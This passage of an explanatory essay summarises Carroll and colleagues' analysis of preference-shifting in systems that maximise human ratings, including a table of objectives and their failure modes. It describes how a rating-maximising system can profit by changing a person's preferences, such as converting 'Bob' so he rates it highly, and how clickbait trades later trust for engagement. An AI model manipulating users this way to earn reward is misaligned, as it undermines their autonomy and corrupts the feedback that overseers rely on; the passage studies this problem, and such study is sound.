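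Under fairly broad conditions, a system that maximises the ratings people give at the time provably has an incentive to influence those people. In the simplest case, the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first after entering the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence is optimal over any sufficiently long horizon. Causing the change may sacrifice a lot of reward, but only once. If it sacrifices 100 units of reward and then brings in 1 more per step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps.

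Myopia is only a partial defence. Clickbait can increase engagement now but reduce users' trust in the recommendations later, so a myopic system will choose it while a far-sighted one may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

They list TAMER among the methods that maximise real-time ratings over the whole interaction. It fits better under their heading "myopic reward", because it considers only the next rating. VI-TAMER is closer to the case they worry about.

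Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ in whose evaluations count. None works well in all of their examples.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob, who then rates it highly |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person's at the start | A man who longs to be a poet becomes one, hates it, and the system keeps him at it |
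| Every possible version of the person must do at least as well as without the system | In Bob's case, the system can do nothing at all |

This is awkward for trainer models, which need a stable aim. A program that treats Bob's conversion as a change in x will ignore what he now says he wants, while one that treats it as a change in g will do as he asks. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. The ratings therefore can't determine which treatment is right, and the model's designer has to choose.

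One reply is that most trainers aren't like Bob. A person who gets used to a well-behaved dog, or who tires after an hour, still wants the same thing from the dog, so it's fairly clear which changes belong in x. Carroll and colleagues accept that their examples are simple and that it can be hard to say what "doing nothing" means for a real system. They answer that simple examples are enough to show that each objective can fail. They also assume that the program knows exactly how a person's preferences change. A real program would have to learn this, but they argue that the assumption strengthens their case, because the choice is hard even with perfect knowledge.

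They are still cautiously optimistic, since people can help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of whose wishes count. But people helping friends usually aren't trying to maximise a rating.
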